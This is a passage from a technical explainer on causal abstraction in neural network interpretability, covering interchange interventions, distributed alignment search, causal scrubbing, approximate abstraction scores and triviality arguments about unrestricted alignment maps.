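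Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the condition includes ordinary agreement on inputs and outputs as well as agreement on what would happen if some internal value were different. The translations need not cover every state of the network or every intervention on it, but they must reach every state of H and every intervention on H that the comparison includes, so that every part of H corresponds to something in the network. The translation of interventions must also preserve inclusion, so if one intervention fixes a neuron and another fixes that neuron along with a second one, the translation of the larger intervention must contain the translation of the smaller.

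Hard interventions on single neurons are often too coarse for trained networks, which tend to spread one piece of information over many neurons and store several pieces in each. *Causal Abstraction* therefore allows operations that modify a mechanism instead of replacing it with a constant. For example, an operation can set the tens digit of a number to 9 and leave the other digits unchanged, which turns 347 into 397.

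Such operations must still behave like hard interventions in two respects. Operations on different targets must give the same result in either order, and when two operations have the same target, the later one must cancel the earlier one. Setting digits meets both requirements. Flipping a value between 0 and 1 fails the second, because flipping twice restores the original value instead of giving the same result as flipping once. These rules let researchers treat the digit as a separate variable, even though no variable in the original model holds only that digit.

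### Grouping neurons into variables

Constructive abstraction is the special case of exact transformation in which the translations come from grouping the network's variables. Each variable of H gets its own group, and the groups can't overlap. Each group has a rule that turns its values into a value of the corresponding variable in H. Neurons in no group are left out. The groups and rules determine both τ and ω, and if the equation above holds, H is a constructive abstraction of L.

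*Causal Abstraction* proves that any such simplification amounts to three operations. The first drops some variables and connects each dropped variable's parents directly to its children. The second merges groups of variables, replacing each group with a single variable whose value is the list of the group's values. The third merges values by treating several of these lists as the same. None of these operations guarantees that the equation holds for the simplified model, so someone still has to check it.

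For the equality network, Geiger, Harding and Icard use these groups:

| Variable in the causal model | Neurons | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | x1 to x4 | The same number |
| B1 | h1 and h2 | 1 if they are equal, else 0 |
| B2 | h3 and h4 | 1 if they are equal, else 0 |
| C | output | 1 if it is 0 or less, else 0 |
| None | g1 to g4 | Left out |

An interchange intervention tests the rule for B2. The base input is (1, 1, 0, 1), and the replacement values for h3 and h4 come from a run on the source input (1, 0, 1, 1).

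| Run | h1 to h4 | g1 to g4 | Output | B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Base, with h3 and h4 from source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last column gives the causal model's predictions. In the third row, B1 from the base input and B2 from the source input are both 1, so the model predicts True. The network's output of 0 also means True. Both ordinary runs gave False, so the intervention can't have produced True by copying an answer from one run into the other. It combined a match from one input with a match from the other, as the procedure requires.

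One success doesn't establish the equation for every intervention. With zeros and ones there are 16 inputs, and therefore 256 ways to choose a base and a source for B2, another 256 for B1, and 4,096 ways to choose a base and two separate sources when replacing both. Fortunately, a pair of zeros and ones can leave its two neurons in only three states: (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Let p be h1 + h2, the size of the difference between the first two items, and let q be h3 + h4, the same for the other two. The rest of the network then computes

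```
output = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99·p − 0.99·q)
```

When p and q are both 0, the output is 0. When both are 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1.98, so the output is also 0. When only one is 1, the output is 0.01. The network therefore outputs True exactly when p and q are equal, regardless of which inputs the values of h1 to h4 came from. This makes the causal model a constructive abstraction of the network on these inputs. *Causal Abstraction* reports a similar computer check of a larger handmade network, whose items are three shapes coded as pairs of random numbers. That network has 81 inputs and more than half a million ways to choose a base and two sources.

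The formula also shows why the weight is −0.99. With +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, which means False, so the network would return True only when both pairs match. With −1, the output would always be 0, because |p − q| can't exceed p + q. A weight of −0.99 leaves a small positive remainder when exactly one pair matches. But when neither pair matches, the correct answer is True, and the network returns False if one difference is more than 199 times the other, which is why it failed on (300, 0, 1, 0). The abstraction is exact for items coded as whole numbers from 0 to 199, but not from 0 to 200.

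### Limits on the claim

The rule for B1 can fail in states that no input produces. Suppose someone sets h1 and h2 both to 1 on an input where the second pair matches. The two neurons are equal, which counts as a match under the rule, so the causal model predicts True. The network outputs 0.02, which means False. No input could have produced this state, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. Geiger, Harding and Icard limit constructive abstraction to what actually happens in the network on its inputs, so the rule for B1 should cover only the three states that inputs produce. An exact abstraction of this kind doesn't describe what the network would do in states that it never reaches by itself.

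Even with this restriction, the condition rules out some procedures that always give the right answer. One such procedure compares the first item with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether the two results agree. It is correct on every input of zeros and ones, because both procedures depend only on whether the number of ones is even. But the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) put all eight hidden neurons in the same state, and the first and third items match only in the first input, so no group of hidden neurons can encode whether those items match.

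Models at different levels of detail can meet the condition for the same network. If we drop B2 from the seven-variable model, so that C depends directly on B1 and the last two items, we get another constructive abstraction of the network. If we also drop B1, only the inputs and the answer remain. This smallest model is true but leaves out all the steps in between.

A second example shows how much the interventions add. *Causal Abstraction* describes a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

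```
y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
output = (y1 + y2 + y3) / 2
```

For 5 and 3, the middle neurons take the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The paper drops y3, merges y1 and y2 into one variable, and reduces that variable to a yes-or-no value for whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The resulting model computes this value and then outputs the larger number. It matches the network on every input, and the paper presents it as a constructive abstraction.

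But the simple model fails under interventions. Suppose we run the network on the input (5, 3) and replace y1 and y2 with their values on the input (1, 5), which are 0 and 4. In the simple model, the second number now counts as the larger one, so the output should be 3. The network outputs (0 + 4 + 8) / 2 = 6, which is neither of the two numbers. A model that keeps the size of the difference correctly predicts 6, because it adds the difference to the sum of the two numbers and halves the result. Both models describe correct ways to find a maximum, so they give the same outputs on ordinary runs, and it takes an intervention to show that only the second describes how the network does it.

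Exact agreement of this kind is much easier to get in networks that somebody designed. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality, they could not find groups of neurons that matched the two verdicts. The grouping worked only after they learned an alignment map, which re-expresses the activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes approximate causal abstraction, which allows a looser match, as the realistic aim for large language models.

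### Whether computational explanation is causal

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that explaining what a system does by citing a computation is a kind of causal explanation, in which the computational model picks out the relevant causes. They take this view from earlier philosophers, among them David Chalmers. According to early accounts, a system carries out a computation if its states can be paired with the computation's states so that one sequence follows the other. Critics objected that such pairings are too easy to find (the "triviality arguments"). Chalmers answered by requiring more structure. He gave the computation a state with several components, and held that a physical system implements it only if the system divides into suitable parts whose causal relations mirror the rules for changing those components, a relation that causal abstraction defines exactly.

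Geiger, Harding and Icard name Piccinini, and Rusanen and Lappi, as philosophers who explicitly deny that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues for a related position about trained networks, giving two reasons to treat them as mathematical objects that, strictly speaking, contain no causes.

Buijsman argues that an explanation of a network is about an abstract object, even though the causes belong to the machine running it. He gives two reasons. The first is that training fits a mathematical function to data, and people who ask for an explanation want to know about that function, not the electrical events in the chip that computes it. The second comes from the philosophy of software. A program can run on many machines and isn't identical with any of those runs. It also sets a standard that a run can fail to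 meet. If a memory fault makes a computer print the wrong label for a picture, the fault is in the computer, and the network's correct output is still the one its weights determine.

Buijsman still uses interventions. According to the philosopher James Woodward, an intervention on a variable must change the variable, cut it off from its usual influences, affect the outcome only through that variable, and be independent of other influences on the outcome. Buijsman argues that changes to a network's inputs or internal values meet all of these conditions once they are stated in terms of counterfactual dependence instead of causation. The output depends counterfactually on an internal value if it would have been different had that value been different.

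The main difficulty for Buijsman's non-causal account is that we explain outputs by inputs and never the reverse, but an equation can be read both ways. One common tool finds the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen output, so "if the output had been different, the input would have been different" can also be true. Buijsman answers that software specifies an order of execution. Any machine that runs the network has to compute the early values before the late ones, and overwriting the output during a run doesn't change the input. He acknowledges that this order gets its direction from causation in actual machines. His account therefore still relies on causes to determine what explains what.

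The best reply on behalf of the causal view is that people can intervene on a running network. Someone can stop the equality network after its first layer, set h3 and h4 to 0, let it continue, and see what it would have output if the second pair had registered as a match. On Woodward's account of causal explanation, which Geiger, Harding and Icard broadly follow, explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it, answering what-if questions like this one, and making some control possible. Geiger, Potts and Icard add that philosophers widely regard causal or mechanistic explanations of how an artifact works as privileged.

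Buijsman could accept all of these answers and still say that a mathematical fact makes them true. The two sides are also closer than their labels suggest. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation as a relation between two abstract causal models, and they say that any precise claim about a physical object must first represent the object as a causal model. Both sides predict the same result for any intervention on a network that runs correctly. The choice between them matters when explaining a hardware fault, because a fault is an event in a machine and no description of the abstract network includes it.

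### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that a network is a deterministic mathematical function from inputs to outputs. But they compare studying it to natural science, because researchers make observations, form conjectures and try to refute them instead of proving theorems. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". Model-level explanations are about the network itself, not the task people use it for, such as medical diagnosis. Ontic explanations cite what is really in the system, whether or not an audience finds them helpful. Causal-mechanistic explanations trace the steps from cause to effect, and falsifiable explanations are ones that evidence could show to be wrong.

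The definition separates this work from methods that look only at behaviour. One of the best known, LIME, fits a simple formula to a classifier's outputs to show which features of an input mattered most. Geiger, Potts and Icard point out that such methods give the same explanation for two networks that behave identically but have different internal structures. A mechanistic explanation has to reflect those structural differences.

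Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define a standard for success, explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful over a set of data to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's own, so matching the network's outputs is not enough. The standard is based on their view that a network which generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the calculations and representations it learned, and that researchers can extract this explanation.

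This standard is stricter than constructive abstraction in one way and looser in another. It is stricter because it compares activations, which the pair-by-pair procedure doesn't specify. "The first pair differs" fits both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the procedure leaves out g1 to g4 entirely. Constructive abstraction permits these omissions, and a description without them would hardly be simpler than the network.

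However, the standard as worded compares activations only on data, without interventions. An explanation could compute every layer correctly but directly from the input, ignoring the previous layer. It would match every activation in ordinary runs but wrongly predict that changing h3 has no effect on the output. The requirement that explanations be causal-mechanistic presumably excludes such an explanation, so the standard works best alongside the rest of the definition.

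Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the whole project depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. Lillicrap and Kording's comparison of image recognition with Go is a reason to doubt it. Causal abstraction can't establish whether the conjecture is true, because the condition for exact transformation is just as well defined for a high-level model with a million variables as for one with seven.

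### Explaining a whole system

The equality network has one task, so a model with seven variables can cover everything it does. Most networks in practical use do far more than any single analysis covers. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that research on explaining AI has mostly followed a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, which picks a method to suit each situation and audience. LIME is one such method, and another tells applicants what would have to change in their application for an algorithm to decide differently. Kästner and Crook grant that these methods are useful for their purposes, but object that no collection of such results explains how the system works or lets anyone predict what it will do in a new setting.

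Kästner and Crook illustrate this with CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. Researchers found that sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this. Highlighting the label as the important part of the picture wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the inside of the model found neurons that respond to both images and written text. This made it easy to explain the error and to predict that other labels would cause similar ones.

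Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should study complex networks the way biologists study organisms. Researchers would look for patterns, divide the system into parts by function, locate those parts and manipulate them experimentally to describe how they work together. Kästner and Crook call such an explanation holistic and distinguish it from what the field calls a global explanation, which may be only a graph of how one input feature affects the output on average. They accept that this research may take much more time and labour than the methods they criticise, but they expect it to bring better prediction and more precise control, which they think safety requires when a system has too many possible inputs to test. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to properly understand those systems' capacities and limitations.

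The argument from prediction is good, and it matches the reason for preferring a causal model to a table of outputs. But the CLIP example only partly supports the conclusion. The researchers explained a surprising error by finding one type of neuron, without needing an account of the whole model. This is good reason to look inside a network, and to expect the findings to apply beyond the case that prompted the search. It doesn't show that anyone can describe the full organisation of a network like CLIP, or that the description would be small enough for a person to use.

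## Testing a causal model against a trained network

For the handmade equality network, a short formula covered every possible interchange intervention. Trained networks rarely have such a formula, and a language model has far too many inputs to test them all. Researchers therefore run a sample of interventions and count how often the network does what the causal model predicts.

### One swap, and then many

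Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab explain the test with a network that adds three numbers. They propose a causal model that adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum and then adds the third. They then choose a place in the network that might hold the partial sum, here one neuron in the middle layer. They pick (1, 3, 5) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. In ordinary runs, the answers are 9 and 15.

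In the causal model, the swap replaces the base input's partial sum, 4, with the source input's, 9, and the answer becomes 9 + 5 = 14. In the network, the researchers run the base input but replace the neuron's activation with the one from the source input. An output of 14, which neither input gives by itself, is evidence that the neuron holds the partial sum.

A network's mistakes can help researchers choose which causal model to test. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. An obvious causal model converts both quantities to one unit and compares them. Another combines two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths that were close, the exact difference in length explained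 only 2% of the variance in how strongly it preferred one answer, while the two cues explained 76%. The researchers then intervened on parts of the activations matched to the two cues, and the answers shifted in the expected direction, which also supports the second causal model.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's:

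```
IIA = swaps where the two outputs agree / all swaps tried
```

The little network from the first section, which answers True only when both inputs are 1, is small enough for a complete count. Suppose its neuron h1 holds the first input and h2 holds the second. There are four possible base inputs and four possible source inputs, so there are 16 ways to swap h1. After each swap, the causal model predicts True if the source's first input and the base's second input are both 1, which happens four times:

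| Source of h1 | Output with base (0, 1) | Output with base (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| (1, 1) | −0.26 | 0.08 |

An output above 0 means True, so the network's output differs from the prediction in one of these four cases. In the other 12, the prediction is False and the output matches it, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%.

Even a swap with no effect would have scored 12/16, because changing the first input changes the right answer in only four of the 16 cases. An IIA means little without this baseline. Researchers often balance their examples so that chance is 50%.

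### Rotating the activations

The failed swap might suggest that the network doesn't use its first input as a separate variable, but the fault lies in the choice of neurons. Each neuron mixes the two inputs, so swapping h1 brings along some of the source's second input and leaves some of the base's first input behind in h2. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the weights of this network simply rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, and rotating the activations back separates them again:

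```
y1 =  0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2      (equals x1)
y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2      (equals x2)
```

If we swap y1 in the case that failed, y1 and y2 are both 1, just as they are on the input (1, 1), so the network answers True. All 16 swaps now agree with the causal model, so the same model and network score 94% or 100% depending on which coordinates we use.

Trained networks often mix information this way because the next layer can use any weighted sum of neurons as easily as a single neuron.

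The same operation works for any direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (2, 0) on the base input and (0, 4) on the source input, and stores a variable along the direction (1, 1)/√2. Dividing by √2 gives the direction a length of 1. The other coordinate is at right angles to it, along (1, −1)/√2.

| | Along (1, 1)/√2 | Across, along (1, −1)/√2 | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
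| Base | 1.41 | 1.41 | (2, 0) |
| Source | 2.83 | −2.83 | (0, 4) |
| After the swap | 2.83 | 1.41 | (3, 1) |

The swap takes the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the base. Converting back to neurons gives 2.83·(1, 1)/√2 + 1.41·(1, −1)/√2 = (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1). The variable is proportional to the sum of the two activations, so the swap changes the sum from 2 to 4, as in the source. The difference between them stays at 2, as in the base. Swapping a single neuron would have given (0, 0) or (2, 4), whose sums, 0 and 6, match neither input.

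*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies this one-direction swap to language models, with a separate learned direction for each layer and sentence position. A variable can also occupy several directions, and the swap then exchanges all of them together.

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, which Sutter and colleagues define as any invertible function that re-expresses the activations of each layer. The function must be invertible so that the researcher can convert back to ordinary activations after the swap and let the network continue. Using only rotations assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode information in directions or linear subspaces (flat regions spanned by several directions). Single neurons are a special case of such directions.

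The hypothesis may be false for some variables. The distance of a point from the centre of a circle, which matters in the pizza procedure, is not a coordinate along any direction, so no rotation can isolate it. A low score with rotations can therefore mean either that the network lacks the variable or that it encodes the variable non-linearly. Non-linear alignment maps could find a variable encoded this way, but if their complexity is not limited, they make almost any algorithm fit the network.

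### Learning the rotation

In two dimensions, a person can find the right angle by hand, but a layer with hundreds of neurons has too many possible rotations. Even searching only over sets of whole neurons quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation by gradient descent, the same method of small corrections used to train networks.

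Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, and the answer that the causal model gives after the corresponding swap. The program runs the inputs through the network up to the chosen layer, rotates the activations, exchanges the coordinates assigned to the variable, rotates back and completes the forward pass. It then computes the loss and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce it:

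```
loss = −log(probability the network gives to the causal model's answer),
       summed over all examples
```

If the network gives that answer a probability of 0.9 after the swap, the example adds about 0.1 to the loss; if the probability is 0.1, it adds about 2.3. Training changes only the rotation. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed, because otherwise the procedure could teach the network the algorithm instead of testing whether the network already uses it.

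The researcher still chooses the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that finding the right number with standard DAS takes a manual search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation. Each coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value replaces the base's, and training moves the boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates.

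A large rotation matrix contains many adjustable numbers, so it could fit quirks of its training examples. The usual remedy in machine learning is to measure IIA on pairs of inputs that weren't used to train the rotation. A good score shows that the swap works on new inputs, but the direction could still be spurious, meaning that swapping it controls the output even though the network doesn't normally use it.

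*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a strict test of this kind for the carry in arithmetic problems with four-digit numbers. The researchers applied Boundless DAS to two checkpoints of a language model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one labelled "Full". They paired problems so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, and counted a swap as successful only if the model then wrote the whole predicted answer. On held-out problems, the IIA was 1.6% for the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and 12.5% for the "Full" checkpoint.

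The scores were hardly better on the problems used to choose between training runs (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting is not the main explanation. The models may not compute a carry as a separate variable at the places tested, they may encode it non-linearly, or the search may have missed it.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

The first demonstration of DAS used the network that Geiger and colleagues had trained on 1.92 million examples of hierarchical equality. For each causal model, they generated 640,000 examples to learn the rotation and another 19,200 for testing. In some examples they replaced the verdict on one pair, and in others they replaced both verdicts, taking each from a separate source input.

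They compared three causal models. Two are the procedures from the first section, one with a result for each pair and one with a result for the first pair only. The third also solves the task perfectly, but until the final step it only keeps track of the first item.

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 1, whole neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on both pairs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
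| Verdict on the first pair | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first item | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

These are the best IIAs across several sizes of network and of swapped subspace, and chance is 0.50. The perfect score came from a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight rotated coordinates for each verdict. With one coordinate for each verdict, the same network scored 0.88. The paper reports the best of three runs, measured on the examples that trained the rotation, so the scores are somewhat inflated. But the differences between them are large. Both causal models with verdicts fit the first layer and the one with the first item doesn't, although DAS searched for a rotation for each in the same way. The fit is poor in the later layers, presumably because the network has already begun to combine the verdicts there.

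A variable in the first layer that behaves like a verdict on whether two items match might instead hold the items themselves, leaving later layers to compare them. Swapping both items together would then have the same effect as swapping the verdict. To check this, Geiger and colleagues kept the learned rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace for the first verdict, looking for a part that held only the first item. The IIA was 0.50 or 0.51, so the network seems to have discarded the items and kept only whether they match.

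The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers used a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They tested a causal model with one variable for the relation between the two words and another for whether the sentence contains a negation. It reached a perfect IIA of 1.00 in layer 9, but the supposed representation of the relation split into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. At that layer, BERT apparently still stored the words and had not yet replaced them with a relation.

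Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on the task. In small networks, the IIA stayed near chance. It rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because DAS had so many random directions to search. A score from a very wide layer should therefore be compared with the score from an untrained network of the same size.

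### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention on a variable is usually meant to change the answer, but one can also swap everything that should make no difference. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this into a general test.

In the proposal's example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, component D combines the two results with "or", and component C is irrelevant. If so, A should do the same job on (5, 6, 7) as on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3, so we can swap its activations between these inputs. C can take its activation from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and, for each component, picks a random input from those the hypothesis treats as equivalent. It makes all the activation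 replacements in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research prefers resampling, which replaces an activation with one from another input, to the more common practice of setting the activation to zero or to its average. A claim that a component is irrelevant usually means that its activations carry no useful information about the current input, not that the network would work without the component. Resampling removes that information but still gives later layers the kind of values they normally receive.

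The score is the share of performance that remains, where 100% is the intact network's performance and 0% is its performance with randomly shuffled labels. Redwood Research tested a small transformer that decides whether the parentheses in a sequence are balanced. Two partial versions of its hypothesis scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. On induction, where a language model continues a repeated sequence by copying what came after the earlier occurrence, the textbook account scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to travel along several more paths.

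In causal scrubbing, more specific hypotheses permit more replacements and so tend to score lower. A hypothesis that treats every detail of every activation as important permits no replacements, so it always scores 100% but explains nothing. A score is therefore informative only alongside the hypothesis's level of detail. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data, because both permit the same replacements.

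### What an imperfect score leaves undecided

The condition for exact transformation nearly always fails for a large trained network. Approximate abstraction instead measures how close the condition is to holding. One chooses a set of interventions and a measure of the distance between the network's translated result and the causal model's, then averages that distance over the interventions. If the distance is 0 when the outputs agree and 1 when they differ, the average is the share of failed swaps, so an IIA of 90% means an average error of 10%. For the network that adds three numbers, a different distance could count an output of 13 instead of 14 as a small error.

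The average doesn't show what the failures have in common. An IIA of 90% on a task with two equally likely answers could arise in several ways. The network might follow the causal model on 80% of swaps and answer effectively at random on the other 20%, agreeing with the model on half of those by chance. It might always follow the model on most kinds of input and never on one kind. Or the swapped part might hold a different variable that usually has the same effect, as h1 did when it scored 94%.

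In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on a logic task with three comparisons, p, q and r, between items in a list. The right answer is True if p and q are both true, or if r is true. The model got 99.7% of test examples right. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), they then found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78.

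To find out where the other swaps failed, Li and colleagues swapped activations in both directions between pairs of inputs that the model answered correctly. They linked two inputs if both results matched the prediction, then looked for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. The inputs fell into two groups. In one, p and q were never both true, so the answer depended on r alone, and in the other, p and q were always both true. Swaps worked within each group but mostly failed between the groups. The place in layer 7 apparently held r rather than the answer.

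This explanation gives roughly the right score. Each comparison is true half the time. If the comparisons are independent and the swap transfers only r, the prediction fails when r is false in the source and exactly one of the two inputs has p and q both true. That happens with probability 1/2 × 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so the expected IIA is 81%, close to the measured 78%. A swap with no effect would score about 53%, so this swap scored far above chance even though it transferred the wrong variable. When the researchers added "p and q" to the causal model as a separate variable, DAS found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the same layer.

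Even a score of 100% can leave parts of the causal model untested. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the causal model's output after each swap and ignores its other variables and its structure. On hierarchical equality, the causal model with two verdicts and the one with only the first verdict predict the same output after any swap of the first verdict, so those swaps alone can't show whether the network computes the second one. Interchange interventions also insert only values that arise on real inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) therefore calls agreement under them interchange abstraction, a weaker relation than constructive abstraction over arbitrary values.

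No general threshold separates a good score from a bad one. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing wrote in a later comment that they most regretted thinking they knew how to interpret its scores. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored around 95%, but they could not tell whether the lower scores meant "mostly right" or "useless". They suggested using such scores while searching for an explanation, then judging the explanation by whether it helps with another task, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail.

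## Why unrestricted mappings make every algorithm fit

Rotating the neurons of the two-input network raised the IIA from 94% to 100%. Rotations are a narrow class of mappings, but researchers who can use any mapping can get a perfect score for almost any algorithm, including ones unrelated to how the network works. Philosophers encountered a version of this problem long before anyone tested causal models on neural networks.

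### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

If nothing limits how we pair an object's states with a computation's states, almost any object carries out any computation. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, made the best-known triviality arguments against accounts that require only such a pairing. Putnam had given such an account himself in 1967.

A traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. An ice cube melting on a table passes through four different states in four minutes. We can pair these states, in order, with red, green, amber and red. By the loose account, the ice cube has then run the traffic light's program. Under other pairings, it has run every other four-step program too. But we couldn't use the ice cube to control traffic, because we would already need to know the sequence of lights to work out the pairing.

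In *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?* (1996), Chalmers replies that the object's parts and their causal relations must match the computation's, which rules out the ice cube. (A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them.) For the ice to carry out the pair-by-pair procedure for hierarchical equality, one part would have to hold the result for the first pair and another part the result for the second. The computation's rules must also hold for cases that didn't happen. If the second result had been different, the ice would have had to end up in a state that stands for the opposite answer, but ice doesn't behave this way.

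In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that causal abstraction isn't safe from triviality arguments if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Causal abstraction had seemed safe because it includes both requirements. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the result an even stronger triviality argument.

### The theorem and its five assumptions

The theorem covers any algorithm that solves a task and can be written as a causal model without loops. For any network that meets five assumptions, it guarantees an alignment map under which the algorithm and the network agree on ordinary runs and after every interchange intervention, including several interventions in one run.

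| Assumption | Meaning | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ended | Inputs made of arbitrary real numbers |
| Distinct activations | No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer | ReLU layers, which can erase differences |
| Reachable answers | In every layer, some activations make each possible answer the clear winner | Some language models with very large vocabularies |
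| Enough room | Each variable gets its own neuron, in the right order, and each layer has a neuron to spare | Networks with too few neurons or layers |
| A correct network | The network gives the right answer on every input | Any network that makes mistakes |

Texts and digital images meet the first assumption. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second with probability 1, provided its numbers have unlimited precision. They found no two inputs with the same activations among the 1.28 million they checked in a small trained network.

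The handmade equality network does not meet the second assumption, because some different inputs produce the same hidden activations. So an abstraction can still fail to fit a network that discards information. But most large networks probably keep their inputs distinct, and the theorem then implies that almost any algorithm can be made to fit them.

### How a free map does the algorithm's work

The little network that answers True only when both inputs are 1 is small enough to show why the proof works. Here is an odd algorithm for the same task:

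```
V = 1 if x1 = x2, else 0
answer = True if V = 1 and x1 = 1, else False
```

The algorithm is right on all four inputs, although the network only adds up weighted inputs and never computes whether the inputs are equal. Suppose the base input is (1, 0) and the source input for V is (0, 0). The swap sets V to 1 and leaves x1 at 1, so the algorithm predicts True.

No rotation can produce that answer. The source input's activations are both 0, so a swap along any direction only removes part of the base input's activations, which are 0.94 and 0.34. These form a vector of length 1, and the swap can't make it longer. The two numbers in a vector of length 1 or less add up to at most 1.41, but the network answers True only when they add up to more than 1.8.

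A free map can produce it easily. We give each of the four ordinary states a code number and write that number in both of the new coordinates:

| Input | Activations h1, h2 | New coordinates u, v |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (0, 1) | −0.34, 0.94 | 2, 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94, 0.34 | 3, 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60, 1.28 | 4, 4 |

Each coordinate now identifies the whole input. We let u stand for V, which is 1 when u is 1 or 4. Swapping u in the example gives the pair (1, 3), which no ordinary run produces. The map must convert this pair back into activations, but nothing so far determines which ones, so we can choose them. The algorithm predicts True, so we choose 1 and 1, which make the network output 0.2, meaning True. Of the eleven other mixed pairs, two need activations that add up to more than 1.8, and nine need activations that add up to less. Once we have chosen these, all 16 swaps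 agree with the algorithm and its IIA is 100%.

The general proof does the same thing one layer at a time. Countably many inputs and interventions produce only countably many states, and the real numbers are uncountable, so every state can have its own code in every coordinate. The spare coordinate in each layer records the base input and any earlier swaps. When a swap creates a new combination of codes, those codes determine the algorithm's answer, and the map converts the combination into activations that lead to that answer. Infinitely many activations lead to each answer, because when one output scores strictly higher than the rest, a small enough change to the activations leaves it highest. Each new combination can therefore have its own activations, which keeps the map invertible.

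In this construction, the network only has to keep the inputs distinct, give the right answers on ordinary runs and be able to produce every answer from some activations. The map supplies the rest of the algorithm, and building it requires running the algorithm on every combination beforehand, much as the pairing for the ice cube required knowing the sequence of lights. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a form of extreme overfitting. Their proof shows that a suitable map exists, but leaves open whether anyone could learn one from limited data.

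### Non-linear maps on hierarchical equality

To find out what researchers can learn in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with a new network. It had three layers of 16 neurons and got over 99% of answers right. They compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so every variable must correspond to a set of whole neurons. The linear map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which splits the activations into two parts, a and b, and changes each part by an amount that depends on the other:

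```
new a = a + F(b)
new b = b + G(new a)
```

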